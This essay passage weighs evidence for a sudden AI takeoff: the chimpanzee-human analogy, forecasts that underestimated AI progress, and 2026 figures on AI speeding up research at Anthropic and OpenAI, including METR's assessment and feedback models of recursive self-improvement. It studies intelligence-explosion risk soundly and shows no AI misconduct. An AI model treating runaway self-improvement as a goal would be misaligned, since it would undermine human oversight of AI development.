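The most disputed evidence for a sudden takeoff comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the effect that humans have on their environment. If a small change to a brain made such a difference, a small change to an AI might make a similar one.

Christiano replied that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not technology, and that a quantity nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so if general intelligence is valuable, they will build a crude version as early as they can. Usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly than it did between chimpanzees and humans.

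AI Impacts made the same objection and added that it is unclear how much of human success comes from being individually cleverer and how much from language, which lets people share what they learn. If language explains most of it, the comparison is weaker evidence of what happens when a single AI gets slightly smarter.

Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, and the same brains turned out to be capable of building nuclear plants. So a modest change in design must be able to bring a very wide range of new abilities, whether or not the designer is looking for them. He found it "very plausibly true" that general intelligence will first appear in a weak AI. But developers could then give that AI a hundred times as much computing power, which evolution couldn't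 do for an early human.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related version of the comparison, which likens evolution to the process that trains an AI. In that version, the AI develops its own faster way of learning, as people did, and its abilities then far exceed those it got directly from training.

Both sides seem partly right. The comparison shows that small differences in design can have huge effects. Christiano has a good reason to expect AI to be different, but that reason doesn't establish how large the difference will be.

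The comparison provides even less information about calendar time. Yudkowsky calls the past 10,000 years of human history an eyeblink beside evolution, and suggests that the equivalent for AI might be a month. Converting 10,000 years into a month requires knowing how fast AI development runs compared with evolution, which the comparison doesn't show. People also took thousands of years to get from farming to nuclear plants with much the same brains.

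### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent AI progress has often surprised forecasters, which might look like a sign of the singularity. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

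| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80%-success time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
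| AI solves a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | The median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters did, yet he put the chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. But his median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

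Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was below the score AI had already reached by then. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

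Whether growth is surprising depends on the forecaster's expectations as well as on what happens. Exponential growth has no singularity, yet it will always surprise a forecaster who expects a quantity to grow by the same amount as it did last year. Suppose the quantity doubles every year, from 8 to 16 to 32. After 16 the forecaster predicts 24, but the true value is 32. After 32 the forecaster predicts 48, but the true value is 64. Every forecast is a quarter too low, and each miss is twice as large as the one before.

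Todd identifies two mistakes of this sort in his own forecasts. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one because he wasn't sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He also didn't fully appreciate that when AI improves steadily, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent.

The best FrontierMath score before OpenAI's o3 model was 2 percent. Over roughly the next year, to the end of 2025, the odds of a right answer rose about 34-fold. By September 2026, less than nine months later, the score had reached 94 percent and the odds had risen about another 23-fold. Measured by odds, progress was somewhat faster in 2026 than in 2025 but showed no dramatic break, and much of the surprise came from watching the percentage instead.

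These misses are still evidence that AI has been progressing faster than most informed people believed, and anyone who relies on their forecasts should allow for that. The misses would be better evidence of a continuing acceleration if forecasters had assumed the faster trend and still guessed too low. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025. This improvement fits a move to a faster trend better than a growth rate that keeps rising, though less than a year of forecasts can't rule out a slow rise.

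Forecasting an event too late is also different from the failure Vinge expected, which was that people would be unable to describe the events in advance. The AI researchers had considered the possibility that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem, but they were wrong about the date by almost thirty years.

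## What measurements of AI research show so far

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how AI was changing their research, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much faster the company's progress had become. Together, these figures measure how much researchers use AI, how much research they get done with it, and how fast AI is improving. The intelligence explosion argument depends on a fourth quantity, the strength of the feedback, which is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

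### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. But writing code is only part of research. Chan and colleagues cite a broader figure from Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

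Both figures measure the use of AI, and even heavy use may raise output only modestly. If the 26 percent is a share of working time, and AI does that work without taking up anyone's time while the rest goes no faster, each person could get about 35 percent more done (1/0.74). The actual gain is probably larger, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely.

OpenAI's researchers rely on AI just as heavily. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a November report with the same main title, OpenAI put the median at $2,400. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run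 checks* (2026) put top researchers' use at $23,000 a day. These figures measure input, so agent time spent on a bad idea counts as much as time that leads to a discovery.

The November report also estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for checking on training runs but 25 percent for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

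These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers delegate harder tasks as agents get better, the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the improvement. The 46 percent figure may also overstate how much of AI research agents could do, because researchers may delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to manage. Agents also need more help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

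### How well AI does research tasks

METR's results on what agents can do alone are more impressive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon METR measures now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour.

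OpenAI's agents complete almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, which would put their time horizon on OpenAI's own research at around three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimates task lengths and success differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the tasks themselves. METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, whereas real research often lacks both.

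METR also tested models on work that requires more judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach skills like these, because success may be hard to define or take a long time to confirm.

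Anthropic tested models on a narrower kind of judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation that someone else had started. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, these figures show that models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers do.

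In the most ambitious of Anthropic's examples, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing power. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

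### From more code to more research

The second quantity, research output, is harder to measure because much of what AI produces is work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it was worth much less than four years of an engineer's time on the most important problems.

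Measures of speed can overstate AI's benefit if people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, estimated how much extra research it represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and everything else they do stays the same, then in a standard economic model their output rises by

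8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

This result depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be than on how easily coding can substitute for other work, which has little effect. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is about 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the increase in code is 4.4-fold after correcting for the extra length. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI helps less with the most important code, then gives a productivity gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. His central estimate is about 2.5 times.

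Computing power for experiments doesn't grow just because researchers work faster, so Kwa uses a formula in which total research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up overall research by about 1.8 times, and doubling overall speed takes a 3.5-fold gain. The formula is a useful correction to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in a March survey. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. Kwa notes that developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

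### Whether progress is speeding up

The growth of METR's time horizon measures the speed of progress, the third quantity. According to Anthropic's June report, the doubling time had already fallen from about seven months to about four, so a doubling time of 3.6 months continues the acceleration. But we can't tell from this how much of the acceleration AI caused, because larger training budgets and reinforcement learning could also make models improve faster.

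The acceleration may not extend to every ability. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but did not find a speedup on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so a change would have been hard to detect.

The best evidence on a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

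Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation behind the public part of this conclusion. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| How METR measured the change in pace | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
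| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It could instead mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are, which would make the combined figure too low.

Anthropic's more recent internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible than public models alone do. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace.

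METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. The public estimate depends heavily on test scores, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum on many of the tests. Capability also has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like degrees Celsius, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points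 a year, which may not be twice as much improvement in research ability.

Even so, Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A large speed-up at one laboratory is therefore now likely, although its size remains uncertain.

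### How a doubled pace fits weak or strong feedback

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a productivity gain much larger than twofold, because AI capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth and compute growth hasn't changed, software has to progress 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If software supplied half, it has to progress three times as fast.

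Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the gain needed by now is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported gains of about twelvefold from internal models.

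Cotra's point about easy ideas also means that the new pace won't last unless research effort grows faster than before. Suppose people and chips increase research effort threefold a year, and the returns to research, r, are 1. Without help from AI, software would then also improve threefold a year. For software to keep improving 2.5 times as fast, research effort would have to grow about 16-fold a year (3^2.5). If people and chips still multiply research effort by three each year, AI has to multiply it by about another five.

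Whether AI can do this depends on the recursive reproduction number, R. If software's growth rate is s and outside inputs add effort at the rate g, then AI adds effort at the rate Rs. When r is 1, software settles at a steady pace once its growth rate matches that of total effort:

s = g + Rs, so s = g/(1 − R)

If R is 0.6, software progresses 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help, and keeps that pace as long as the outside inputs keep growing. A nuclear pile below its threshold responds to an outside source of neutrons in the same way. The July estimate of 0.56 by Cunningham and colleagues implies software progress about 2.3 times as fast. That estimate and METR's are too rough for their agreement to mean much, but the overall pace can clearly double without R exceeding 1.

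The next table shows four laboratories where software is now progressing 2.5 times as fast as it used to. It uses the research equation with λ and β both equal to 1 and assumes that better software helps research immediately.

| R | Software pace now | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
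| 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 15 | no solution |

In the first laboratory, most of the speed-up fades, even though its AI keeps improving and does more of the research every year. In the second, the speed-up lasts, but only because the research effort from people and chips keeps growing. Progress in the third accelerates for a while, then levels off at five times the old pace. The feedback amplifies itself only in the fourth. According to the equation, that laboratory's software would become infinitely good after about 18 months, but delays between models would prevent this in practice.

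It would be hard to distinguish the first three laboratories with measurements as uncertain as METR's. If software previously supplied two-thirds of overall progress, their overall pace after a year would be 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 times the old pace, all within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The fourth laboratory would be distinguishable much sooner.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require something like the case in the fourth row, but the doubled pace alone is no reason to prefer that case to those in the second or third.

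Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He considers three links in the loop separately:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.
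- **From more labour to more research effort.** The speed-up counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping at all. But a shortage could still limit progress later.
- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the speed-up may have come from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made progress easier. If so, each unit of research effort now brings more improvement than he had assumed.

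The growth in Anthropic's computing power throughout the period weakens the evidence for the second link. METR was confident that this growth had not sped up, but computing power was still increasing, and an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue without the extra chips.

### The data that would separate the cases

Reports of rising AI use can't show whether a speed-up will fade, continue or amplify itself, because all three are compatible with AI doing more of the work. Three other kinds of data could:

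1. **Output per unit of computing power across successive models.** For each new model, a company could report how much training compute it now needs to reach a fixed level of ability. This would separate better software from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues add that estimates of r require data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last even though research effort keeps growing at the same rate, r is falling.
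2. **The length of each cycle.** This is the time between a model starting to help researchers and the arrival of a successor built with its help. Main training alone can take three months or more. If an extra gain grows by 20 percent per cycle, it takes almost two years to double with six-month cycles but less than four months with one-month cycles.
3. **The causal effect of better AI on research speed.** Surveys and counts of code can't establish this, because researchers choose when to use AI and what to use it for. A company would have to assign models to researchers at random and compare the results of their research.

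However, randomized trials are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of AI's effect on developers was missing some of the developers and tasks that would gain the most from AI. It attributed this mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, although it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that it had probably underestimated the effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest comparing a new model with the previous one, which might avoid much of this problem because nobody would have to work without AI.

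Such a trial would also come closer to measuring the feedback, because R depends on what the latest improvement adds. The total benefit of AI compared with no AI can be large even if that improvement added little.

Some of the other data already exist. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's progress in algorithms and details of its bottlenecks, but could not publish them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report figures like these, in a standard form, to governments and outside auditors.
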